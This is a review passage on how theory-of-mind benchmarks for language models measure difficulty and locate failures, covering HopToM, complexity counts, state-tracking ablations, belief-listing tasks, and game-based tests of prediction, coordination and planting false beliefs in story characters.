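Counting the events a solver must track does not rule out lucky answers. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the right answer matches either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real final location. A model that drops a layer of belief, as GPT-4 often did, can still be right.

HopToM (You et al.) therefore uses main questions that each need a separate event for every layer. Each of its 100 stories comes as both a narrative and a dialogue, with one main question at each order from first to fifth. Its control questions have a similar depth of wording, but either have an easier structure or share their answer with a shorter question.

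| Model answering directly on HopToM | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

These models had to answer without extended reasoning. With it, the four models' average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 60.5% on fourth-order questions and from 21.9% to 57.9% on fifth-order questions. Current models can therefore answer many of these questions when they are allowed to reason at length.

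The controls give the best evidence that effective order matters. In a small test, people answered 41.7% of the fourth-order controls correctly, but only 6.7% of the main fourth-order questions. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, also did clearly better on the controls than on the main questions at the second to fourth orders. GPT-6 Sol showed a smaller gap, and the other three models did badly on both. The people read only three stories and could not look back at them, so the test also measured memory, and their scores are not comparable with those of models that had access to the text while answering.

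Even on HopToM, more layers do not always make a question harder. Scores barely change between the fourth and fifth orders, and two of the models improve. In these stories, each added layer depends on an earlier event, so the answer to a fifth-order question is one of the object's first locations. You et al. suggest that a model could answer correctly by naming an early location. The 200 questions at each order also come from only ten basic plots, with changed names, objects and wording, so success or failure on a single plot can move a score by ten points.

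### Longer stories

Length is easier to measure than depth. *EnigmaToM* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 9.85 events for ToMi, 26.49 events for Hi-ToM and 23.14 utterances for FANToM. He and colleagues counted 8.86 lines in ToMi. Xu and colleagues' figure is probably higher because they used the corrected version, which adds sentences that give the containers' locations. FANToM's utterances are much longer than ToMi's sentences, so an average FANToM conversation has about 500 words and an average ToMi story about 40.

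With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 76.7% on ToMi and 52.1% on Hi-ToM in tests by Xu and colleagues. Most of the gap arises because ToMi's answers were easier to guess: its questions had two possible answers, while Hi-ToM's had 15. GPT-4o covered 53% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on ToMi ((76.7 − 50) / 50), and 49% on Hi-ToM ((52.1 − 6.7) / 93.3). After adjusting for guessing, Hi-ToM was only slightly harder, even though its stories were almost three times as long.

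Hi-ToM compares stories with one, two and three rounds, and models did score lower on the longer ones. But extra length can come from more moves to follow or from irrelevant remarks about who likes which box. Extra characters make a story harder only if they take part in events that affect the answer. A useful measure has to separate those events from the rest.

### A measure that separates relevant from irrelevant events

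Huang and colleagues based their measure on cognitive load theory, which separates the mental effort that material itself requires from the effort caused by the way it is presented. In their version for theory-of-mind tests, the solver must track what the question is about, such as an object's location or someone's belief about it. The solver must also consider the rest of the story long enough to decide that it does not matter.

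They divide a story into stretches during which the thing in question stays the same, and start a new stretch at each change. The number of stretches is its statefulness, which they write as T_obj. They count the stretches for everything else in the story in the same way, and call the total statelessness. Irrelevant changes should cost less effort, so they multiply that total by a discount, τ (tau):

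complexity = T_obj + τ × (sum of T for everything else)

Take this invented story:

1. Bob and Alice are in the kitchen, and an apple is on the table.
2. Bob leaves.
3. Alice puts the apple on the floor.

If the question is where the apple is, the story has two stretches. The apple is on the table through the first two sentences and on the floor after the third. Bob's departure does not change the apple's location.

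If the question is where Bob thinks the apple is, there are three steps to track. Bob sees the apple on the table, then he can no longer see it, and then it moves without his knowledge. He believes throughout that it is on the table, but the solver has to register all three steps to know that his belief has not changed. The apple's actual location has two stretches, before and after the move, which are weighted by τ because the question is not about them. With τ at 0.1, the complexity is 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2. If the question is where the apple actually is, τ applies to Bob's belief instead, and the complexity is 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3.

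Under this measure, a false-belief question is harder than a reality question about the same story, which seems right. A deeper belief counts as another thing to follow, so the formula applies at any order, but Huang and colleagues did not test it on higher-order questions. Most of the items they examined had between one and five relevant stretches.

### Applying the measure to five benchmarks

Huang and colleagues labelled 50 items by hand from each of five benchmarks. They tried values of the discount τ between 0.05 and 0.2, and the table uses their averages for τ = 0.1. The last column shows the lowest error rate they report for any model that reasoned step by step.

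| Benchmark | Relevant (T_obj) | Irrelevant | Complexity | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 2.44 | 59.42 | 8.4 | 60% |
| Adv-CSFB | 3.24 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 29% |
| ToMi | 2.62 | 4.27 | 3.0 | 37% |
| MindGames | 1.22 | 5.24 | 1.7 | 45% |
| SocialIQa | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.1 | 26% |

FANToM ranks first only because of its irrelevant events, which contribute 5.9 of its 8.4 points. On relevant events alone, it would rank third, behind Adv-CSFB and ToMi. This fits the benchmark's design. To know what Priya missed, the solver needs only to notice when she left, what people said while she was out, and when she returned, but it has to search the whole conversation to find these events.

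The five benchmarks stay in the same order for any discount τ between about 0.014 and 0.44, but the size of FANToM's lead depends heavily on τ. When τ increases from 0.05 to 0.2, FANToM's complexity goes from 5.4 to 14.3, while ToMi's rises only from 2.8 to 3.5. The theory does not fix τ, so a designer cannot use the measure to determine whether FANToM is twice or four times as hard as ToMi.

### Does complexity predict errors?

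Huang and colleagues report a strong correlation between complexity and error rates. In the table above, the most complex benchmark has the highest error rate and the least complex has the lowest, but among the three in between, error rates fall as complexity rises. MindGames is less complex than ToMi and Adv-CSFB but has a higher error rate than either.

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.79 across all five benchmarks, but about zero without FANToM. The rank correlation across all five is 0.6, and random shuffling would produce one at least that high about one time in six. Five benchmarks are too few to establish much, especially when one is so different from the others.

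Huang and colleagues correlated complexity with the average error rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA3-70B, whereas the table shows the best result for each benchmark. The averages could correlate more strongly with complexity. However, the five benchmarks differ in question format and chance level as well as in the number of events, and those differences could also affect the averages.

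The logic puzzles in MindGames contain few changes for a solver to track, yet the best step-by-step score was 55%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The measure misses this difficulty because a solver can record every event correctly and still fail to work out what follows from other people's ignorance.

A better test would compare individual items instead of whole benchmarks, since Huang and colleagues' labels vary within each benchmark. ToMi's statefulness averages 2.62 with a standard deviation of 1.68, so some of its items have one relevant stretch and others have four or more. If models make more errors on the second group when story length and answer format are the same, the count reflects a real source of difficulty. A designer could also write pairs of stories that differ only in one relevant event, or only in ten irrelevant ones. The sizes of these effects would give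 an estimate of τ, so researchers would not have to choose its value.

### Splitting a story into its states

Huang and colleagues also turned their idea into a prompting method, Discrete World Models. They divide the story into parts and give them to the model one at a time. After each part, the model describes the situation and what each person believes. It then answers the question with these descriptions in its context.

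If statefulness measures how many situations a solver must keep apart, the best number of parts should be close to it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best with four parts on Adv-CSFB (statefulness 3.24), three on ToMi (2.62) and FANToM (2.44), and one on MindGames (1.22) and SocialIQa (1.00), so the match is close. This is better evidence for the measure than the error rates are, because FANToM's many irrelevant events did not raise the best number of parts. But Huang and colleagues tried only one to five parts and picked the best afterwards, and neighbouring numbers may have given similar results.

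The method raised the best score on FANToM from 40% to 58% and on Adv-CSFB from 71% to 84%. It made no difference on ToMi and lowered the score on SocialIQa, where the stories are too short to need dividing.

Later results with GPT-4o differ on how much Huang and colleagues' method helps. On FANToM, *EnigmaToM* and *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* both report a score of 45.3% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. With Huang and colleagues' method, *EnigmaToM* reports 46.5% and *Algorithmic Primitives* reports 70.9%. The two teams asked different mixtures of questions in different formats, which may explain the gap.

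On MMToM-QA, the benchmark of simulated households, the method lowered GPT-4o's score from 61.4% to 36.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A summary of the situation after each part can easily omit that someone walked past an object, because nothing changed, yet that is often the best clue to what the person wants. Such omissions would explain a fall towards 50%, but a score well below that suggests that the summaries led the model to wrong answers, or that it failed to answer in the required form.

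### The number of states depends on the reader

*Algorithmic Primitives* objects to counting states on the more basic ground that a story has no fixed number of them, because the number depends on what the observer already knows. Its example is Picasso's painting *Lover in a Beret*. A person sees a face at once and only then picks out the eyes and nose. An equally intelligent alien that had never seen a face would see a collection of shapes, and would have to keep track of many more things before it could ask what Picasso meant.

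Disagreement over what counts as an event matters less for generated stories than for natural ones. When a program has only a few actions, such as entering, leaving and moving an object, its designer has already decided what counts as an event. Two people who label a ToMi story with the same instructions should count nearly the same number of events. *Algorithmic Primitives* accepts that such benchmarks avoid the problem, but argues that they therefore test little beyond whether a model can recover the designer's rules.

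Conversations have no such list of actions. Suppose Tom and Lena discuss packing for ten turns after Priya returns. One annotator might treat this as a single irrelevant topic. Another might count one change each time Tom or Lena learns something, and another for Priya, who is now listening. The second approach seems closer to what Huang and colleagues did, since they found an average of 59 irrelevant changes per item in FANToM. If their conversations were about as long as those that Xu and colleagues measured, this average would be more than two changes per utterance.

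The objection therefore applies most strongly to the figure that ranks FANToM first. If annotators had grouped the irrelevant talk into six topics, FANToM's complexity would be 2.44 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.0, about the same as ToMi's and below that of Adv-CSFB. Neither way of counting is wrong. The lower figure roughly describes the task for a model that can skim a discussion of packing as one unit, and the higher figure for a model that processes each remark separately. Huang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have learned to pick out the relevant parts, which amounts to a smaller τ for those models.

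Designers can still make the count useful by writing down what counts as a change, having two people label the same items independently, and reporting how often they agree. The count of relevant events should be more reliable than the count of irrelevant ones, because the question determines what annotators have to follow. For irrelevant material, it may be better to report the length in words, which requires no judgement, and to measure its effect by testing each model with and without it.

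## Finding the step at which models fail

Counting events shows how much a solver has to follow. To find where a model goes wrong, researchers split a question into steps, do one of the steps for the model, and measure how much its score improves.

### Five steps in one question

In the earlier story, Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry after Sally has left the kitchen. To say where Sally will look for it, a solver has to:

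1. Read the events: Sally leaves, and then Anne moves the milk.
2. Track the state: the milk is now in the pantry, and Sally was out of the kitchen when it moved.
3. Work out perceptual access: Sally did not see the move.
4. Infer the belief: Sally still thinks the milk is in the fridge.
5. Choose the answer: she will look in the fridge.

A model that answers "the pantry" may have failed at any of these steps. Suppose it gets 60% of such questions right from the story alone, and 80% when the story comes with a list of who saw what. The list halved its errors, so about half of them arose at the third step or earlier. We can't attribute all of those to the third step, because a correct list also makes up for mistakes in reading and tracking.

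The method works only if the help doesn't give away the answer. A note saying that Sally thinks the milk is in the fridge, for example, would raise the score just by stating the answer. A model may also ignore the help or misread its format, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the model could already do that step.

### Handing the bookkeeping to a program

Yi, Zhu and colleagues used this method in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. They applied it to MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, which simulate people in their homes, and to FANToM, whose characters miss parts of conversations. Their tool, PDDL-MIND, is named after the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes an action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it.

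The team wrote rules for a fixed set of seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. (The published code has "hear" instead of "ask".) For example, a person can open a cabinet only if they are in the same room. Afterwards, the cabinet is open and the person has seen everything inside.

For each question, GPT-4o translates the starting situation and then the events into this notation. A program goes through the events in order, skips any that break the rules, and updates its records. GPT-4o then answers the question from those records, reasoning step by step.

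The team also ran two reduced versions. In one, GPT-4o answers from its own list of events, without the program's records. In the other, it also has to come up with the actions and rules itself.

| GPT-4o | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Model makes up the rules | 74.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| Parsed events only | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
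| Verified states (full version) | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |

People scored 82.5% on MMToM-QA and 93.5% on MuMA-ToM. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because of unreliable parsing and state tracking, not poor reasoning about beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 also gained 19 to 39 points from the full version.

Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from the parsed events, which raised its scores by 16, 38 and 29 points. The program's records added another 11, 9 and 5. However, GPT-4o wrote the list of events itself, so it could evidently read the events well enough when that was its only task, and its low plain scores don't show that it lacked this ability. It may have skipped the step or done it badly when it had to do everything at once. It kept most of the improvement even when it had to make up its own rules.

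The plain scores are not quite comparable with the others. On MMToM-QA, the plain average weights questions about goals more heavily than questions about beliefs, while the full version's average weights them equally. With equal weights, the plain score would be 64.4%. On FANToM, the full version scored 78.5% on the same mix of questions used for the plain score. Neither correction changes the overall pattern.

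### What still went wrong

Yi and colleagues read 40 of the full version's failures, 20 from each household benchmark. The program's records were wrong or incomplete in 13 of them. In the other 27, the records were right, but GPT-4o made an error of belief or counterfactual reasoning. About 12% of all answers were wrong, so these reasoning errors affected roughly 8% of the questions. With only 40 cases, the true share of failures due to reasoning errors could be anywhere from about 52% to 80%. None of the cases came from FANToM, which had the highest error rate.

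One of the 13 shows how the program can cause a mistake. David walks to a kitchen cabinet, opens it, closes it and is about to open another. GPT-4o recorded the first cabinet as a place to stand instead of an object in the kitchen. The rules then didn't allow David to open it, so the program dropped those actions and had no record that he had looked inside.

In one of the 27, Karen opens and closes the fridge and then the microwave, which has a bag of chips in it. The question is whether she has been looking for chips or a remote control. The keyed answer is the remote control, because she saw the chips and left them. GPT-4o identified this but still chose the chips, because nothing she did suggested a remote control.

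That is a mistake under the benchmark's assumptions, but people rarely look for a remote control in a fridge. Some of the 27 errors may therefore come from the implausibly placed objects that Kim and colleagues found in MMToM-QA.

### How much of the bookkeeping is theory of mind?

For each action, the "verified states" gave GPT-4o the person's location and lists of the objects they had seen and the remarks they had heard, which is more than a record of where everything is. Those lists supply perceptual access, which the ATOMS inventory counts as part of theory of mind. In FANToM, a list of what Priya has heard nearly reveals whether she knows about Porto.

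The MMToM-QA results suggest that these lists helped. GPT-4o's score on belief questions rose only from 85.3% to 91.0%, while its score on goal questions rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 93.3% to 92.7% on belief questions and from 51.5% to 89.0% on goal questions. Goal questions often depend on what someone saw and left behind, which the lists make easy to check.

Yi and colleagues are therefore right that the models could usually infer a goal once they had good records. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models had lost track of the objects or of what the person had seen. Testing the models with two versions of the program's records, one with only the locations of people and objects and one that adds what each person saw and heard, would distinguish between these failures. The team also acknowledges that the gains may partly reflect how well the rules fit these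 benchmarks.

Training results give another reason to doubt that state tracking explains all of the failures. Sclar and colleagues had found that models often fail questions that every character would answer the same way. They then trained five models on different mixtures of ExploreToM stories. The models scored well on ToMi only when a large share of their training stories had at least one question that the characters would answer differently. If ToMi tested little besides state tracking, training on stories without such questions should have helped too. However, training on those stories may also teach a model to always name the object's real location, which would lower its ToMi score for a different reason.

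*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) argues that a system with a good model of the world should in principle show theory of mind, since other minds are part of that world. Rivière, Jones and Trott found partial support for a link between the two in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026). They tested Olmo2 13b, an open-weight model, at many points during its training. Besides the usual false-belief questions, they asked the model where the object was at the start and end of the story, who had first put it away and who had moved it.

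The model generally learned to report the facts before it learned to answer the false-belief questions, which fits the order of the five steps. But it could not reliably identify who had first put the object away, even though it tracked that person's belief better than the belief of the character who moved the object. The mover always knew where the object was, but when a sentence began "Marta thinks", with Marta as the mover, the model tended to choose the old location.

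The five steps therefore describe what the task requires, but this model did not seem to work through them in order. It is fairly small and had to complete a sentence without reasoning first, so the leading models may work differently.

### From what someone perceived to what they believe

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested the third and fourth steps separately. They recorded who perceived each sentence in 600 ToMi items and each utterance in FANToM's short conversations. Eight models asked to name the perceivers averaged 78.1% on ToMi and 92.6% on FANToM.

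The team then gave the models the correct perceivers and asked the benchmarks' original questions. In another version, they deleted everything the character in question had not perceived. The table averages the five models that have published scores for every version. FANToM's scores are low because the benchmark uses all-correct scoring.

| Questions | Original text | Perceivers listed | Only what the character perceived |
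|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, true belief | 69% | 90% | 79% |
| ToMi, false belief | 67% | 58% | 98% |
| FANToM, true belief | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| FANToM, false belief | 1% | 2% | 23% |

On FANToM's false-belief questions, GPT-4o scored 0.6% with the perceivers listed and 57.1% after the deletions. It scored almost as high, 56.6%, when the deletions relied on its own judgement of who had heard what. It therefore did not fail at working out perceptual access, at least when asked to do that separately.

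Jung and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty inferring what a character believes from what the character perceives. They attribute this to weak inhibitory control, the ability to hold back irrelevant information. Here, the irrelevant information is whatever the character missed.

But besides removing a distraction, deleting Anne's move usually leaves the story with only one place where the milk has been, so a solver can name that place without inferring a belief. This probably helps explain why scores reached 98% on ToMi's false-belief questions but only 79% on its true-belief questions, where both places remain in the text. Deleting the move solves the problem whether the models had failed to ignore what Sally missed or had failed to infer that her belief stayed the same.

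On ToMi, the lists of perceivers unexpectedly raised the average score on true-belief questions by 21 points and lowered it on false-belief questions by 9. The lists seem to have made the models more likely to assume that characters know what happened. The scores for the original text may come from a larger set of questions, but a sampling difference is unlikely to explain shifts this large. A team that tested only false-belief stories would have concluded that the lists only lowered performance.

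Some errors may occur at the last step, when the model answers the question. SymbolicToM, an earlier method that also keeps only what the character knows, scored higher on ToMi's true-belief questions. Jung and colleagues suspect this is because SymbolicToM changes "Where will Bob look for the celery?" to "Where is the celery?". If they are right, the models already had the information they needed, and the mention of Bob led them to the wrong answer.

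The results from Yi and colleagues fit this better than their conclusion suggests. On FANToM, adding records of who had heard what to the parsed events raised the score by only five points, the smallest such gain on the three benchmarks. Jung and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so their results may not hold for current models.

### Asking for every belief in a story

A model can answer correctly despite mistakes at earlier steps. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks models to write down what everyone in a story believes. The benchmark has 895 stories from ToMBench and 22,343 reference statements. About a third of the statements are facts about the story's world rather than anyone's beliefs.

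In the first stage, the model lists the facts and each character's beliefs. In the second, it receives the reference statements and labels each one in seven ways. The labels cover, for example, whether the statement is true, how the character came to believe it, and whether the knowledge is private, shared by some characters or public.

The first stage uses F1, a score that combines precision (P), the share of the model's statements that match the reference list, with recall (R), the share of the reference list that the model found:

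F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one published example, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office, but her colleague Xiao Li occupies it. The model writes six statements, and all of them match the reference list, so precision is 100%. The reference list also has six statements, but the model misses the one saying that the two are colleagues, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. F1 is 91%. A model can't get a high F1 by listing everything it can think of, which lowers precision, or only what is certain, which lowers recall.

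Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1, 61.6%, scoring 78.5% on facts but only 52.9% on first-order beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at labelling, with 86.0%. Every model was weak on knowledge access, scoring between 56% and 75%. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that models extract what happened fairly well but struggle to work out which characters know it.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference statements and labels. The team chose it after comparing several models' statements and labels with human ones on 21 other stories, where Claude's statements had an F1 of 72.9% and 94.4% of its labels were right. A list of statements as good as the human one might therefore score only about 73% against Claude's. No one checked the finished set by hand.

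GPT-5 decides which statements match, and it agreed with people on about 88% of these decisions. Replacing it with Llama-3.3 70B, which agreed with people less often, raised the scores of the five models compared by 14 to 19 points. The models' order barely changed, so the rankings are more reliable than the scores.

Lists of beliefs are also open-ended. Xiao Hong surely believes that she and Xiao Li are colleagues, but the reference list includes this only as a fact. A model that listed it among her beliefs would lose precision even though the statement is true. This probably makes F1 lower for beliefs than for facts, even when a model understands both.

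Models probably make some of the labelling errors because they are unfamiliar with the scheme. Seven of the models labelled 91% to 94% of statements correctly on the 21 stories, where they saw examples first, but only 78% to 86% in the main test, where they did not. The two tests also used different stories and reference labels, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. Still, the rules for knowledge access are not obvious. For instance, a belief that someone keeps to themselves counts as private even if everybody saw the event it is about. The three human annotators agreed on the knowledge access label in 85.9% of cases, less often than on any other label.

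The models ranked differently at listing characters' beliefs than at answering questions. Gemma-3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering ToMBench's questions about the same stories. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing what had happened. The models did the two tasks separately, though, so a mistake in the list doesn't prove that the model made the same mistake when it answered.

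### Deciding whether to think about minds at all

All five steps assume that the solver already knows it has to consider someone's beliefs. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) argues that deciding whether to consider them is a separate step, and that most benchmarks skip it. In its account, a person first decides whether other people's mental states matter and how many layers of them to consider, then works out what those people believe.

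People can get the first decision wrong by thinking too little about other minds, and so may miss a rival's bluff. They can also think about them too much, which takes effort and may lead them to suspect a partner of meaning harm. When people cooperate, they can often rely on shared habits and norms instead.

A typical benchmark question, such as "Where does Anne think Sally will look?", shows that beliefs matter and how many layers there are, so the solver doesn't have to work this out. Wagner and colleagues argue that the remaining task is mostly a logic problem. To support this, they took 100 questions from Hi-ToM and 100 from FANToM and asked models only for the order of belief that each question required.

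| Model | Hi-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 100% | 92% |

The models got exactly the same scores with and without the stories. This is surprising because a longer prompt usually changes at least a few answers, but it fits the claim that the question itself reveals the order. A solver can get most of the Hi-ToM questions right by counting how often "think" appears.

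The experiment therefore shows that these benchmarks don't test the first decision, but it doesn't show that models would make that decision well without such clues. A model that names the right order may also fail to use it. GPT-4 often seemed to drop layers of belief when it answered Hi-ToM's deeper questions, and Wagner and colleagues accept that a model can identify the right order and still stop too early.

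SimpleToM is a partial exception to their criticism. Its behaviour questions don't mention what the character knows, and GPT-4o scored much higher on them when it was reminded of its own answer about what the character knows.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a prototype that shows whether a language model decides to reason about mental states. The model gathers the relevant knowledge and writes code to do this reasoning, but only if the problem calls for it. The paper compares this with brain-imaging studies in which one brain network responded strongly to stories about what people think but not to stories about physical representations, while the language network responded equally to both.

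Designers can test the decision without building such a system by asking two questions about the same story, neither of which mentions beliefs. After Anne has moved the milk, they could ask which door Sally will open first to get it, and which door she has to open to get it. The answer to the first question is the fridge, where Sally believes the milk is, and the answer to the second is the pantry, where it actually is. A solver that never considers beliefs will get the first question wrong, and one that always answers from Sally's belief will get the second wrong.

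## Testing through games and actions

A question about which door Sally will open tests only whether the solver can predict what she will do. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models because they test only this kind of prediction. We usually assume that a person who can predict what someone else will do will use that prediction when deciding how to act. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of a language model, so a benchmark has to test what the model does.

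### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. They measure prediction by accuracy and adaptation by regret, which is how far a player falls short of the best possible play against a particular partner:

regret = sum over all rounds of (best player's points − model's points)

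In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win scores 1 point, a tie scores 0, and a loss loses 1 point. If the partner always plays rock, the best player scores a point every round by playing paper. A random player averages 0, so its regret is about 1 per round.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
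|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 predicted almost every move its opponent made but played no better than chance. In early tests, such models chose the three moves about equally often, which is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent but a poor one against somebody who always plays rock. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this failure to act on correct predictions the "knowing-doing gap". SimpleToM had shown a similar gap with written stories.

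By contrast, the distilled DeepSeek model, a reasoning model, won nearly every round even though it got more than a third of its predictions wrong. It did much worse against a partner that played tit-for-tat, with a regret of 0.91 per round.

Riemer and colleagues also suggest checking whether a game requires adaptation by taking the best strategy against one partner, playing it against another, and measuring the regret, which is how far the score falls below the best possible score against the second partner. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best move against a partner who always plays rock. It ties against one who always plays paper and loses to one who always plays scissors, so the regrets are 0, 1 and 2. The average is 1, so a player can't do well against all three with one fixed move. If the average were close to zero, one strategy would suit every partner, and a good score wouldn't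 be evidence of adaptation.

### Is losing a game a failure of theory of mind?

A game also tests strategy, planning and the ability to follow instructions, so a model can play badly for reasons other than poor theory of mind. The best evidence for this comes from Riemer and colleagues' follow-up, in which they told Llama-3 70B what move its partner was about to make. The model then had nothing to infer about its partner and only had to know which move beats which, yet its regret was 0.24 per round, about the same as when it reasoned step by step without being told (0.21). When they removed the record of earlier rounds from the prompt, its regret rose to 1.28, which is worse than random play.

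Riemer and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not respond rationally even to correct information about its partner. That matters to anyone who wants to let a model act on its own. But a player that knows its partner's next move and still loses has failed to apply the rules of the game, not to understand its partner, so "functional theory of mind" is a misleading name for the missing ability.

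The prediction scores are also less impressive than they look, because a model only has to continue a pattern to predict that a partner who has played rock 50 times will play it again.

A control condition can separate planning from theory of mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a persuasion game in which the player must work out what someone believes and wants to change what that person does. People did better than OpenAI's o1-preview at this game. In a second version, which needed a similar amount of planning but told the player the other person's preferences, o1-preview did better than people. Weak planning therefore doesn't explain why the model did worse in the first version.

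### Choosing the same word without communicating

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, introduced a game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. A Schelling point is an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to choose it. The researchers, who work at Google, designed the game so that the best answer depends on who knows what:

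1. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, in separately shuffled orders. One word is typical of each profession, one is loosely related to both, and one is a common word related to neither.
2. The prompt tells each player whether they know the other's profession and whether the other knows theirs.
3. Each player picks a word. They win only if they pick the same one.

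In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It suits both professions, so they don't have to guess whose word to use. |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor should pick the surgeon's word. The surgeon knows that the tailor can do this. |
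| Neither | bicycle | Neither can expect the other to pick a word from a profession they don't know about. |

Each model plays ten scenarios under three knowledge conditions, with three different prompts: to answer immediately, to reason step by step, or to reason about what the other player knows. This makes 90 games per model and 1,260 across all 14 models, ten of which are Google models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time when both players knew each other's profession and when only one did. Most other models agreed on the expected word in fewer than half of the games even when both players knew, and typically in 20% to 30% when only one did. When neither player knew, most succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the prompt about the other player's knowledge and almost never with the other two prompts. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompt.

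The 20% to 30% success rate in the one-sided condition is about what a pair could achieve without either player considering what the other knows. If the surgeon thinks only about surgery and always picks "scalpel", the expected word, and the tailor picks at random, they succeed 25% of the time, compared with once in 16 games if both pick at random. Most of the failures came from the player who knew more, who picked their own word or the shared one.

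### Are the expected words the right ones?

"Scalpel" is the easiest of the three answers to defend, because the surgeon's profession is the only one that both players know. "Bicycle" is more doubtful, because both players could reasonably choose "stitches" even though their prompts reveal neither profession. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon, and a surgeon who sees "fabric" might guess that the other works with cloth.

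The players could also agree without thinking about who knows what. If both always picked the first word in alphabetical order, they would win every game in every condition. Rocca and colleagues would count many of those wins as accidental because they expect a different word, but the players' only instruction is to match. When neither player knows the other's profession, the alphabetical rule gives the expected word in six of the ten scenarios, which is more than most models managed. Picking the first word on the list would also be sensible if both players saw the same order, but the orders differ and the players aren't told this.

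Ten scenarios are too few for precise scores, and two of them are nearly the same, since both pair a tailor with a surgeon and use "fabric" and "scalpel". Each combination of condition and prompt has only ten games per model, so a model that succeeds in three of them could have a true success rate from about 11% to 60%. No human results exist yet, so we don't know whether people would choose the expected words.

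Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, was the best player and judged the players' written reasoning. The judging can't have affected the success rates, which depend only on the words the players chose. But writing the scenarios might have given Gemini an advantage, because a model is likely to agree with its own sense of which words are typical of a profession.

The explanation of the failures depends more on the judge. Rocca and colleagues attribute most failures in the one-sided condition to players misjudging or ignoring what the other player knows. They have not yet measured how often people agree with Gemini's labels. The judge also found many failed games in which players described everyone's knowledge correctly but still chose different words, as one would expect if strategy is part of the problem.

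### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) reverses the false-belief task by giving the model a list of beliefs and having it choose events that will produce them. For example, a story might have to end with a laptop in reception and Olivia in the cafeteria, wrongly believing that the laptop is in the break room. The stories use the same kind of rules as ExploreToM.

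One solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. If the model moves the laptop before Olivia leaves, she will see it being moved. The characters follow every instruction and do nothing on their own, so the model never has to persuade anyone.

Each of the 120 sets of goals combines one to three basic goals, some of which involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. Each set appears in five settings, such as a hospital and a hotel, making 600 tasks. In 440 of them, at least one belief must be false. Six models attempted every task, and 40 people did 15 each. The models also answered questions about ready-made stories in which the same goals had been achieved. They passed a story only if they answered every question about it correctly.

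| | Questions, false belief | Acting, false belief | Acting, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% | 86% |
| People | – | 55% | 89% |

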